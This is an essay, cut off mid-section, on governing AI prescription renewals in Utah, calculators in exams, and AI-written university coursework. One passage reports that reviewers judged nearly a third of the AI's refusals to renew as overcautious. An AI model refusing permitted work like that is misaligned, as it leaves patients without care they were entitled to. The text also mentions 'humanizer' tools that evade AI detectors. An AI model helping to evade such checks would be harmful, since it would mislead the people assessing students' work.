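A patient picks her medicine from a list of about 190, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and pays $4. The chatbot confirms in a national pharmacy database that she has a valid prescription and asks about her medical history. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes her to a doctor. It may not prescribe controlled drugs, start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment plan. Fortune (2026) reported that state officials hoped to cut costs, prevent gaps in treatment and ease the workload of rural doctors.

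Doctronic's doctors are to reduce their oversight of AI prescription renewals in three phases. In phase one they approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two they review renewals after the AI has issued them, and in phase three they review only a random sample. Azra Bihorac's *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that the first phase covers 250 requests in each group of medicines and the second covers the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a less strict phase two, in which the company will check only 10% of cases.

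New York made surgeons perform ten keyhole operations under supervision, and Utah's first phase works in a similar way. It has the same weakness, because serious errors are rare. If doctors found no harmful renewal among the first 250, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, by the same calculation as for the lawyer who tests a sample of contract summaries:

0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

After 1,250 harmless renewals, the highest plausible rate of harm would be about 0.24%, or one renewal in 400. That might be acceptable for a hay fever tablet, but not for a drug that can cause serious harm at the wrong dose.

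### The board objects

Utah's medical licensing board had no part in the decision. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs it, said that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news and were essentially told "no, you don't have a say in it". He was speaking only for himself, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. According to the story, a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the programme.

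On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by eight doctors and three physician assistants. They argued that every refill requires a new review of doses, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and that patients who skip this review might stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot, on the grounds that a doctor was still approving every renewal. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division wrote that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the AI would screen for side effects and interactions and escalate difficult cases. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and, in a footnote, accused it of sidestepping the state's open-meetings law by acting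 outside a public meeting.

The board worried about what would happen once doctors stopped approving each renewal, and the state replied that doctors were still approving them. The state was right that patients were not in immediate danger from unsupervised AI. But by Collingridge's reasoning, phase one was also the easiest time to pause, because few patients or pharmacies depended on the service yet.

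Medical organisations took up the board's complaint. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board in a June letter to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. In March, AMA member Roxanne Tyroch had proposed a resolution to the association's section for doctors in private practice. It would have the AMA draft model laws to stop AI from replacing doctors in prescribing or managing care, and to stop FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI. The AMA's adopted policy is less absolute and calls for a qualified doctor who can override the AI, "with few exceptions".

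On 30 July eleven organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen (2026), a large union and Physicians for a National Health Program, wrote to FSMB asking it to press state boards to oppose AI renewals until their legality and safety had been reviewed. They warned that doctors under pressure to work fast would approve the software's proposals without properly checking them, which fits the experiments with radiologists and hospital clinicians. They asked boards to require records of when doctors override AI, and not to assume that oversight exists because a doctor's name is attached to a system.

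The letter also argued that officials with expertise in technology should defer to licensing boards on medical questions. Abbott would have seen this as a contest over who controls the work, and some of the signatories represent people whose jobs are at stake. Their argument may still be right, but their stake in the outcome is a reason to look at the results.

### What Doctronic's figures measure

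Fierce Healthcare reported that over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those cases agreed 91% of the time. When that doctor asked for more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and one or the other found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

The method behind the 97% figure favored the AI. A renewal counted as a success if either of two doctors approved it, and the second doctor looked only at cases where the first had hesitated. A stricter test would also have sent some of the approved renewals to a second doctor, who might have objected to a few. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered.

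Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, requires blood tests for safe use. Jaiswal and colleagues noted in JAMA Internal Medicine that the public documents do not show that the AI system has access to a patient's test results or her doctor's notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, as quoted in Nonalgorithmic. If the doctors reviewing the case can't see the results either, they may agree with the AI because both lack the same information.

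The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and reviewers thought 31% of those refusals were too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Fewer needless refusals would help patients, but the doctors' earlier approvals would be weaker evidence about the changed system.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents and classed the disagreements between doctors and the AI as minor-to-moderate risk at most, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained figures for January to September, which Nonalgorithmic summarises. The AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, and in 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over a safety concern.

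A comparison with ordinary care is missing. The licensing board described a careful reassessment at every refill, but a busy doctor may approve some refills without one. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, blames patients' failure to take their medicines for 125,000 preventable deaths a year and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. Even if his figures are too high, refusing or delaying a renewal can also hurt people. The agreement between Utah and Doctronic (2026) requires monthly reports on complaints, harms and how often doctors agreed with the AI, but it does not explicitly require an estimate of how the same patients would have fared with their own doctors.

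### A larger programme with more doctors involved

The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after launch, and the service remained open in mid-November 2026. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's figures. The AI office has set up a joint working group with the licensing board. "We don't want a sense that there's any kind of infighting," the office's director, Zach Boyd, told Fierce Healthcare.

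The state approved more pilots despite the objections. A second company, Legion Health, won approval to renew some psychiatric drugs. In September, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for creams and other topical acne treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Doctors will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 500 daily after the AI has issued them, and then check a weekly sample. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, had warned of this kind of expansion in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, though she considered most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low-risk.

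Nolla said it had worked with the medical board before launch. If so, the board's letter changed how Utah prepares its pilots, but Utah still runs them. Tyler's work suggests that board members will accept the programme more easily now that they have a say, even if they would have decided differently.

The federal government could still intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor who advised the FSMB committee in 2024, pointed out that a state can waive its own laws but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA permission. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to step in, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

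### When no doctor made the decision

In May 2026 FSMB announced a working group on AI in medical practice. The group will focus on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no supervision by a doctor, and will draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards. The 2024 committee had already advised boards to check whether their legal definition of practising medicine covers those who provide care, "human or otherwise".

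Its main rule depends on putting a particular doctor's licence at risk, so it fails in these cases. Suppose that in phase three the AI renews a heart drug for a woman whose kidneys have begun to fail, and she is harmed. The doctor who first prescribed the drug did not decide to renew it and may not know it was renewed. The doctors who reviewed earlier batches never saw her case. Doctronic has no medical licence to lose. A board that regulates only doctors therefore has nobody to discipline, and no doctor had a personal reason to be careful with her renewal.

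Jaiswal and colleagues list five parties who might share responsibility for such a mistake: the developer, a contracted doctor, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient. Doctronic's terms of service disclaim any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require private arbitration of disputes. But the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, and the company carries malpractice insurance, so the patient might still get some compensation.

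Unlike medical boards, Utah's AI office can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which could stop the whole system much faster than a disciplinary case usually stops a doctor. But the same office approved the pilot, and it would have to learn about the harm before it could act.

Several proposals could fill the gap in accountability. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed formal licences for AI medical services, which a regulator could revoke. The AMA wants developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for their failures. A board could also make a named doctor responsible for a whole system, including its list of drugs, its rules for escalation and the size of the sample that people check. Although she could not answer for each prescription, she could answer for how the system works, and her licence would again be at risk.

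A board could not judge any of this without seeing what information the AI had about a patient and why it approved the renewal. The 2024 committee recommended that developers build tools that boards can audit, and the eleven organisations asked that records be preserved. Utah's agreement exempted Doctronic from the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it on request.

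## Calculators in mathematics examinations

Examination boards aren't professional bodies, but like universities they control a qualification that people need. They used that control to make rules for the pocket calculator, which pupils had begun using before schools agreed on whether they should. Examiners can watch candidates for three hours and decide what they may have on their desks, whereas a medical board seldom sees a doctor at work.

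### Calculators reach the classroom

Pocket calculators cost hundreds of dollars in the early 1970s. By 1976 some sold for $8, and *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math*, by the historian Everill (2025), describes how schools and teachers had to work out their own response. In 1976 an administrator in the Princeton school district said the danger might be in ignoring the question "because the kid has them anyway". A national advisory committee had suggested in 1975 that pupils from eighth grade up (about age 13) should have calculators for classwork and exams (EdTech Magazine, 2016).

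The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the main American organisation in the field, could only make recommendations, because states and school districts made the rules. Delta-K's *Minicalculators in our Schools 1975* (1976) reprints a statement of September 1974 in which NCTM urged teachers to use the calculator "in imaginative ways to reinforce learning" and did not mention examinations. NCTM went much further in its *Agenda for Action* (1980), recommending that mathematics programmes "take full advantage of the power of calculators and computers" in every grade. Young children would still spend much of their time learning number skills without a calculator, but pupils should have one whenever a long calculation took more effort than it was worth as a lesson.

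Opponents feared that basic skills would decay. *Computational Skill Is Passe* (The Mathematics Teacher, 1977) reported a survey in which 84% agreed that many workers and consumers still needed fast, accurate arithmetic. One reason they gave, that calculators would not soon be as easy to find as pencil and paper, turned out to be wrong. John Saxon, who sold back-to-basics textbooks, had a better argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*. He thought that only long drill gives children the number sense they need to use a calculator intelligently, which could be true however cheap calculators became.

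The quarrel grew heated after NCTM called in 1986 for calculators at all grade levels. Teachers picketed its meeting in Washington, according to *The great calculator debate* in The Christian Science Monitor. Two years later, NCTM asked the heads of the state school systems to endorse its position, which led to the longest debate of their annual meeting (Mathis, 1988, *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say*). Yet NCTM had already accepted in *A Position Statement on Calculators in the Classroom* (1979) that pupils must still learn to compute. The two sides disagreed mostly about how much written practice children needed, and at what age they could do without it.

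### What the studies measured

Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart tried to settle the question of decaying skills in 1986 by combining 79 studies in a meta-analysis. Each study compared pupils who used calculators in lessons with pupils who did not. Because the studies used different tests, Hembree and Dessart converted each result into an effect size, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores (the standard deviation). Suppose the calculator group averages 63, the other group averages 60 and the standard deviation is 15:

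(63 − 60) ÷ 15 = 0.2

"Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education: A Meta-Analysis" (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that average pupils even improved a little. The exception was fourth grade, when children are nine or ten, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold average pupils back. This could be chance, since the analysis covered every grade from kindergarten to twelfth, but many children are also still mastering long multiplication and division at about that age.

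Pupils scored much higher when they could use calculators in the test as well, but the higher scores are weak evidence of what they had learned. A girl who gets 8 of 20 multiplications right by hand and 19 right with a calculator knows no more arithmetic in the second test. Only the pencil-and-paper results bear on Saxon's worry. An earlier review of 34 studies, *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, also found that pupils' computation benefited most when the test allowed calculators, and found little gain in their understanding of concepts.

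Aimee Ellington later repeated the exercise with fewer studies. Her doctoral dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), combined 53 studies, and her better-known 2003 article covered 54. In the article, pupils' computation and problem-solving improved when calculators were part of both lessons and tests. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no harm to skills. Dessart supervised her doctorate, and she based her methods on Hembree's, so her work is not a fully independent check on theirs.

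Both meta-analyses mostly cover lessons that added calculators while still teaching written arithmetic, so they can't show what would happen if schools stopped teaching it, as the computer scientist Anthony Ralston proposed in Mathematics Education Dialogues' *Groping and Hoping for a Consensus on Calculator Use* (1999). An Australian project came closer to testing this by giving calculators to children before they had learned the standard written methods. It followed a thousand pupils and eighty teachers for three years. The pupils did better overall than a comparison group from the same schools, including on mental arithmetic.

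Anthony Gardiner, a British mathematician who had marked thousands of competition papers, believed that arithmetic fluency had collapsed within ten years among the very best students after British schools took up calculators in the 1980s. He had no comparison group, and much else in British schools changed in those years. But average results across ordinary classes could hide a loss among the strongest pupils.

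### How the examination rules changed

The College Board runs the Advanced Placement (AP) program, which lets American high school students study university-level subjects. It allowed calculators in the AP Calculus examination in 1983 but banned them a year later, in fairness to students who had none, according to *Is AI the new calculator controversy?*, an article in the Lane Tech Champion, a high school newspaper.

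In September 1986 the Board and the Mathematical Association of America brought teachers and test-makers together to reconsider the use of calculators in examinations. The group's recommendations appear in *Calculus for a New Century* (Steen, 1988). The group judged that falling prices had "essentially resolved" the problem of unequal access. It wanted tests in which only some questions needed a calculator, because knowing when to use one is itself a skill, and it advised against calculators on the SAT for the time being.

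The Educational Testing Service, which wrote the examinations, then tried out a calculus exam on nearly 7,000 students from more than 400 high schools. *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use* (Morgan and Stevens, 1991) reports that the first section had 40 questions meant to be answerable without a calculator. About half the students were allowed to use one, and it helped them substantially on three questions. The questions also measured students less consistently when calculators were available. Careful writing could therefore keep calculators from giving much advantage on most questions, but banning them from that section was safer.

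From May 1995, AP Calculus students needed a graphing calculator, which draws curves as well as doing arithmetic. Time reported that 121,000 students were about to take the examination under the new rule. Students without a calculator had to sign a waiver promising not to challenge their scores. Within about twelve years, the Board had gone from banning calculators because some students had none to requiring them for everyone.

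The SAT first allowed calculators in the spring of 1994 but did not require them (Education Week, 1994). In 2016 the College Board divided the mathematics section into 20 questions without a calculator and 38 with one, according to *SAT Calculator List*, a guide from the test-preparation company Prep Expert.

England also allows calculators in only some papers of the GCSE, the main school-leaving examination, which pupils take at about 16. They sit three mathematics papers and may use a calculator in the second and third but not the first.

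Some examinations have dropped the split between calculator and no-calculator parts. England's A-level, which pupils take at about 18, now allows calculators in all its mathematics papers. The College Board ended the SAT's split when it moved the test onto computers, with a graphing calculator built into the software. But AP Calculus has kept its no-calculator parts for more than thirty years.

### Why dividing the paper worked

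A divided paper makes clear what each part measures. In the part of a calculus examination without a calculator, a student might have to find the area under the curve y = x² between 0 and 3, using a rule she has learned:

3³ ÷ 3 = 9

In the calculator part of the exam, a student might have to find the area under y = √(1 + x³) between 0 and 2. No integration method taught in the course gives this area exactly, so she sets up the integral and uses the calculator to get 3.241. The College Board's *AP Calculus* rules require her to show the integral as well as the number. If the question asks for the lowest point of a curve, she must show the calculus even if her calculator has a button for finding it.

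The rule is also easy for an examination board to enforce. The board can publish a list of approved models, as the College Board's *AP Exams Calculator Policy* does, and have supervisors check what is on the desks. In 1986, American actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, approved only one model for some of their professional examinations, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Significant Moments in the History of Calculators on CAS Exams*. A teacher with thirty pupils has less control. Countryman and Wilson (1991), two teachers at a Philadelphia school, wrote in *Living in a Mathematical World* that they had once barred calculators from some classes and parts of some tests. They gave up partly because some pupils had calculators in their wristwatches, and partly because they thought pupils ought to use the tool.

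Teachers of examination classes could not stop pupils using calculators at home, but this became much less of a problem once part of the examination banned them, because a pupil who never practised without one would do badly on that part. Teachers therefore did not need to detect calculator use in homework, whereas disclosure rules at journals depend on authors admitting what they did in private.

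The divided exam paper did not end the wider argument, which was mostly about younger children. Cavanagh (2005) reported in *NCTM Elaborates on Position on the Use of Calculators in Classrooms* that NCTM was still facing criticism that year, when it issued a statement stressing "balance" between calculators and written methods. Everill also credits the Common Core (a set of shared state standards) and Texas Instruments' work with teachers and textbook companies for calming the dispute.

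There is some evidence that the AP rule changed teaching. *The Rise* (Digital Promise, 2019) reports that before 1995 almost all the examination questions required students to apply rules for derivatives and integrals, and that afterwards many more required them to explain why a method worked. Teachers had to use graphing calculators in the course, and the course description also called for practice with paper and pencil. American calculus teaching was already changing for other reasons, so the examination can't explain all of the change, but it plausibly had some influence because teachers prepare students for what it will test. A Tennessee teacher told NCTM in 1999 that her county still banned calculators because local people objected to them on state tests.

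Teachers seem to have found the compromise acceptable. Of the more than 360 NCTM members who sent in their views that year, none wanted to ban calculators from schools entirely, and most thought pupils should first learn to do the relevant mathematics without them. That view roughly matches an exam with one part taken without calculators and one part with them. These members chose to reply, so they may not represent all teachers.

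### Cost, access and the questions themselves

Requiring a calculator adds to the cost of taking an examination. In *Big Calculator*, Jerz quotes an article in which one family paid $90 for a graphing calculator in 2006, and the design and price have barely changed since. Countryman and Wilson thought a requirement would be fairer than leaving the choice to pupils, because school districts would then have to provide calculators, as they do safe sports equipment. The 1999 replies give this some support. Nearly all came from schools that supplied calculators to pupils who needed them, though some pupils still had more powerful ones than their classmates.

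The effect of a better calculator is hard to measure. In the 1991 trial, students with advanced models scored higher on both sections than those with ordinary scientific calculators. The first section needed no calculator, and a calculator made much difference on only three questions, so probably many of the students with advanced models were stronger at mathematics anyway. Girls also found the questions requiring a calculator relatively harder than the other questions, so adding such questions could widen a gap between groups even if everyone had the same machine.

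The College Board tries to limit the advantage of owning a better calculator by writing questions that need at most four functions: drawing a graph, solving an equation, and finding the numerical value of a derivative or an integral. Building a calculator into the examination software goes further because every student gets the same one for free, though students who have practised with it at home may still do better.

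Questions are harder to write when calculators are optional. Asking for 17 × 24 tests arithmetic only in candidates who don't use one. *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test* (Dorans and Lawrence, 1994) examines how optional use affected the difficulty of SAT questions and the comparison of scores between tests. An examination divided into calculator and non-calculator sections avoids much of the problem because examiners know when writing a question whether candidates will have a calculator.

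Some mathematicians object to requiring a graphing calculator at all. Nonpartisan Education Review's *Advanced Placement Calculus is not College Calculus* argues that no concept in calculus needs one, and that the examination keeps an obsolete machine on sale. Trevor Packer, who runs the AP programme, replied to a similar criticism in Valley News' *Experts chart a path to learning calculus* (2018) that students could use calculators on only a third of the questions. This answers the charge that calculators dominate the examination, but doesn't address whether they are obsolete. In the same article, the mathematician David Bressoud said that schools kept the old machines partly because computers and phones made cheating easier.

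The 1986 meeting had recommended against any upper limit on how powerful a calculator could be. Ten years later, Tes' *Exam hall ban on super calculator* (1996) reported that Scotland's examination board had banned the TI-92, which could manipulate algebraic symbols, because it might give some pupils an unfair advantage. According to *Calculators and Computer Algebra Systems* (Taylor, 2025), which an English examination official wrote decades before it first appeared online, software of this kind could do much of the routine algebra and calculus examined at A-level. The divided examination paper therefore needed a second rule to keep the permitted calculators simple.

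### Where the comparison with AI fails

People who favour AI in schools often point out that the panic about calculators passed. When the College Board republished Countryman and Wilson's article in 2023, the introduction suggested that "AI" could replace "calculator" in a passage without seeming out of place. Everill thinks the analogy is strained. She argues that calculators were accepted in classrooms only after decades of debate and through choices that could have gone differently.

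A calculator does only the calculation, so a student finding an area bounded by the curve y = √(1 + x³) still has to know that the area is an integral and where it starts and ends. Generative AI can also read the question, choose the method and write the explanation, so requiring students to show their working no longer proves that they understand it. The College Board could list four calculator functions and write questions around them, but nobody could write a similar list for a chatbot.

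Calculators are also reliable. If a student presses the right keys, she gets the right answer to the precision shown, so she mainly has to watch for her own mistakes. A chatbot can give a wrong answer with a convincing explanation, and a beginner may be the least able to notice. Better models make fewer such mistakes, but this gives students even more reason to give them the whole task.

Examiners had time to adapt because the calculators they permitted hardly changed. Nearly twenty years passed between the first cheap models and 1994, when the SAT allowed them, and the TI-84 Plus, which Texas Instruments introduced in 2004, is still used in classrooms. Everill notes that teachers did not want calculators to advance as fast as computing did. An examination board that approved a particular chatbot would have to reconsider within months, and the company could change the underlying model without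 changing the chatbot's name or telling anyone.

Supervised examinations can also limit the use of AI, and universities have begun to separate supervised assessment from open work in which AI is allowed. Supervision suits mathematics because a student can show much of what she knows in three hours. A history student cannot fit a term of archival reading and dissertation writing into an examination.

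## Universities and AI-written coursework

Dissertations are the hardest case, but students also write ordinary essays unsupervised. More than 90% of British students have written take-home essays for marks and 55% have sat remote online exams, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report*. Markers see only the finished text, which gives little evidence of who wrote it.

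Researchers at the University of Reading submitted ChatGPT's answers in five undergraduate modules without telling the markers. The markers missed 94% of them and on average gave them half a grade more than real students' work, according to *The Perfect Storm* (2026), a report by the Quality Assurance Agency (QAA), which reviews standards at British universities. The study came out in 2024, and today's models write better.

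### How many students use it

The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, found in 2024 that 66% of undergraduates used generative AI and 53% used it for work that counted towards their marks. By 2026 the figures were 95% and 94%. The latest survey covered 1,054 full-time undergraduates, according to Advance HE's *Governance News Alert*. But Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reported a survey of more than 6,000 students at UK universities in which almost a third did not use AI in their studies. The surveys may have reached different kinds of student, or asked them at different times.

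Both surveys count a student who asks a chatbot to explain a lecture as a user, so neither measures cheating. The largest study of generative AI use among American undergraduates, published in *Science* in May 2026, included self-reported cheating. It covered more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities. About two-thirds used generative AI, and nearly 40% used it at least monthly. At least 9% of the users, or about 6% of all respondents, said they had used it to cheat. The rate was 7% among monthly users and 26% among daily users.

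The students answered the survey in spring 2024. Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, a co-author of the study, told Kapoor, a writer at the university, that the survey already felt like something "from a past life". He and his colleagues asked about cheating indirectly to encourage honest answers, but a student who did not realise she was breaking a rule would not have reported it.

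Some students also knowingly deny using AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites a study of 70 undergraduates that looked at how the students had worked as well as what they said. More than half of those who showed clear patterns of AI use denied it. The sample is small, but the finding is a reason to treat the 9% as a minimum.

### Bans, then detectors

Some universities at first banned or restricted ChatGPT. In January 2023 Sciences Po in Paris barred students from using it without declaring it, except in supervised coursework, and threatened offenders with expulsion. The University of Hong Kong announced a temporary ban the next month and said it would treat unauthorised use as plagiarism. By the following academic year it was giving students access to AI tools.

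Few universities now ban AI by default. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, examined 55 policy documents, most of them from universities, and found that four prohibited AI by default. Nearly half the documents were British, and Ansari was the only person classifying them, with help from an AI model, so the count is only a rough guide to universities in general.

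Many universities that restricted AI turned to AI detectors to catch students who used it anyway. Turnitin, whose software they already used to find plagiarism, added a detector in April 2023 and said it would wrongly flag less than 1% of human-written documents.

Early detectors mostly measured how predictable a text was. A chatbot writes a sentence piece by piece, gives each possible next word a probability and usually picks a likely one. To test an essay, a detector runs a language model over it and notes the probability of each word the writer actually chose. Suppose four words in a row have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. The standard measure, called perplexity, is

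(1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4))^¼ ≈ 2.2

which means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two words each time. A writer with more surprising habits, whose words have probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.1, scores about 18. The detector flags essays with low scores.

Companies train newer detectors on large collections of human and AI text, and the software learns which features distinguish the two. In both designs somebody has to choose a cut-off, and a stricter one catches more AI essays but also flags more honest students.

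A plagiarism checker gives the marker a source to compare with the essay, but an AI detector gives only a score. A student who wants to challenge the score usually has to show how she wrote the essay.

### What a small error rate does

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector, and AI wrote 1,000 of them. The software catches 80% of those, or 800. It also flags 2% of the 9,000 honest essays, or 180. That makes 980 flagged essays, of which

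180 ÷ 980 ≈ 18%

are innocent. If AI wrote only 200 of the 10,000 essays, the detector would catch 160 of them and wrongly flag 196 others, so most of the accused students would be innocent. The same software is therefore less trustworthy in a department where few students cheat.

The risk also builds up over a degree. A student who writes 30 honest essays and runs a 2% risk with each has a 45% chance of at least one false flag:

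1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

This assumes that the errors are random. If the software keeps misreading the same students' prose, fewer students will be wrongly flagged, but those who are will have to defend themselves repeatedly.

Early AI detectors misclassified some groups' writing far more often than others'. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, and all seven flagged the same 18. They rarely made this mistake with essays by American eighth-graders. People writing in a second language tend to use common words in common patterns, which the detectors misclassified as AI writing.

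That study was small, and detectors have improved. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial products. The best, Pangram, could catch nearly all the AI text while wrongly flagging at most 0.5% of human text. It also worked on text that had been through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to look human. If a detector with a 0.5% false-flag rate caught 950 of the 1,000 AI essays in the example, it would also flag 45 honest ones, so about one in 22 accused students would be innocent.

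This suggests that the 2023 result is out of date. Chirikov told Kapoor that newer detectors were better but expected humanizers to keep pace. A more lasting problem is that most universities now permit some uses of AI, so proof that AI produced a sentence does not prove that the student broke a rule. She may have written the paragraph herself and then used a chatbot to correct the English, as many reviewers at machine-learning conferences did with their reviews.

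### Accusations and evidence

Vanderbilt University in Tennessee turned off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and it calculated that even with a 1% false positive rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

Australian Catholic University kept its detector longer, until March 2025. It recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to an October 2025 investigation by the Australian broadcaster ABC. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and it withheld her results while she was applying for her first job. The university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. The detector's error rate could have been higher or lower than that, because staff may have suspected some students for other reasons and dismissed some cases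 for lack of proof.

Other universities have also rejected AI detectors. Of the 23 documents in Ansari's sample that took a position on detectors, 16 rejected them, five treated their results as only an indication and one required their use. The other 32 documents did not mention them.

Students in England and Wales who exhaust their university's appeals can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). OIA's *Casework note* sets out what it expects of a university that suspects a student of misusing AI:

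- The university has to prove its case, and the student does not have to disprove it.
- It must tell her in writing what she may have done and why it thinks so, and give her all the evidence, including any detector report.
- It should weigh the detector's limits and look at other evidence, such as her notes, drafts and earlier work.
- If it questions her about the essay, it should allow for how long ago she wrote it.
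- It should consider whether her disability or first language has made her writing look suspicious.

The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning that misconduct must be more likely than not. In the example of 10,000 essays, a flag alone would meet that standard, because 82% of the flagged essays were AI-written. The main protection for the 180 innocent students is therefore the expectation that the university will look at other evidence.

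The OIA receives few complaints about AI, almost all from students who have been through a misconduct procedure. The OIA suggests that students have less reason to complain when a university treats a first offence as a chance to teach them the rules. The number could also be low because universities rarely pursue cases. A member of staff told the QAA that they could "just about still" establish misuse, but that it took an enormous amount of time.

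### Two lanes

The University of Sydney bases its rules on the assumption that it can't detect AI in unsupervised work. Its two-lane model, which staff proposed in 2023 and the university introduced in 2025, classes every assessment as secure or open. In secure assessments, such as written, practical or oral examinations, staff supervise students and control whether they can use AI. In open assessments, such as take-home essays, students may use AI, and teachers are responsible for showing them how to use it well.

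The model excludes take-home essays with rules such as "AI for grammar only". Nobody can check whether students follow such a rule, so it mostly disadvantages those who do. Under the model, each part of the assessment measures either what students can do alone or what they can do with the tools they will have at work, much as some mathematics exams are split into calculator and non-calculator papers.

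A supervised test in every course would be expensive, so the model's designers want universities to plan the secure lane across a whole degree. For instance, a history department might examine students orally at the end of each year and leave most essays open.

Australia's regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency, has pushed other universities in a similar direction. In 2024 it asked every institution for a plan to deal with generative AI. In guidance the following year, it treated detecting AI use in unsupervised work as close to impossible and described three ways to protect the integrity of a degree. A university can place secure assessments at chosen points across the programme, put at least one in every unit, or combine the two.

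The University of Bath also uses two lanes. Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) write in *Making AI work for students* that this has made its assessments more resilient, but they give no measurements. Most other British universities are further behind. In its reviews, the QAA more often found two-lane models planned in policy documents than established in practice.

The open lane could also harm learning. Ansari cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students. Those who practised with an unguided chatbot did much better on the practice problems, but worse than other students in an unaided exam in the same session. A student who has AI write her open essays may not find out how little she has learned until the secure examination.

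The prospect of that examination may also persuade her to do the work. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning*, a study of students' experiences, found that assessment design was more strongly associated than any other factor with whether AI supported learning or replaced it. Students who would never have to show their understanding had less incentive to acquire it. The students in well-designed courses may have differed in other ways, but teachers of AP Calculus could rely on the same incentive.

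### What the English regulator recommends

The Office for Students (OfS), which regulates English universities, has become more cautious about unsupervised work. In June 2025 it argued in *Embracing innovation in higher education* that resisting AI would be "a temporary solution" with significant costs. In November 2026 it published the results of a study with Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching, and told universities that secure assessment would often be the most effective kind.

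The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026) draws on conversations with more than 200 staff and 91 students or student representatives, from at least 127 institutions, between June and September 2026. According to the report, students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without having the knowledge the work is meant to test. Detectors do not reliably identify AI use. Universities usually cannot establish whether a student has followed their AI policy, and students are often unclear about what it allows.

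The regulator recommends examinations, presentations, performances and practical tests in controlled conditions. It also supports tasks in which students use AI as a professional would, if universities design them carefully enough to show what the students themselves know.

These findings come from interviews, round tables and an online survey, so they show what people in universities believe and have experienced, not how many students hand in AI-written work. The Reading experiment better supports the main conclusion, that unsupervised essays are weak evidence of a student's ability.

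The Office for Students' *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026) reports that universities had asked how the regulator's existing conditions applied to AI. The new guidance is therefore another extension of an existing duty, that of making sure a degree reflects what a student has achieved. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, agreed that relying on detection is futile, but found the conclusions fairly obvious. She thought universities needed more help with how to change assessment, since most have little money for it and some staff resist.

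Policy Exchange, a think tank, had asked for much firmer action that August. It argued that unsupervised online exams fail existing requirements, and that regulators should make universities show that their methods work (MLex's *UK universities need stronger exam regulation to keep pace with AI* (2026) summarises the report). Seventy per cent of universities planned to keep such exams, according to Times Higher Education. The article also gives the Solicitors Qualifying Exam, which replaced law schools' own tests, as an example of employers no longer relying on universities' marks. But that exam dates from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so it cannot have been a response to generative AI.

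### Policy and daily practice

British universities have written many rules, and students often can't tell which apply. The QAA looked for the reasons in its reviews of universities, round tables with staff and online focus groups with students.

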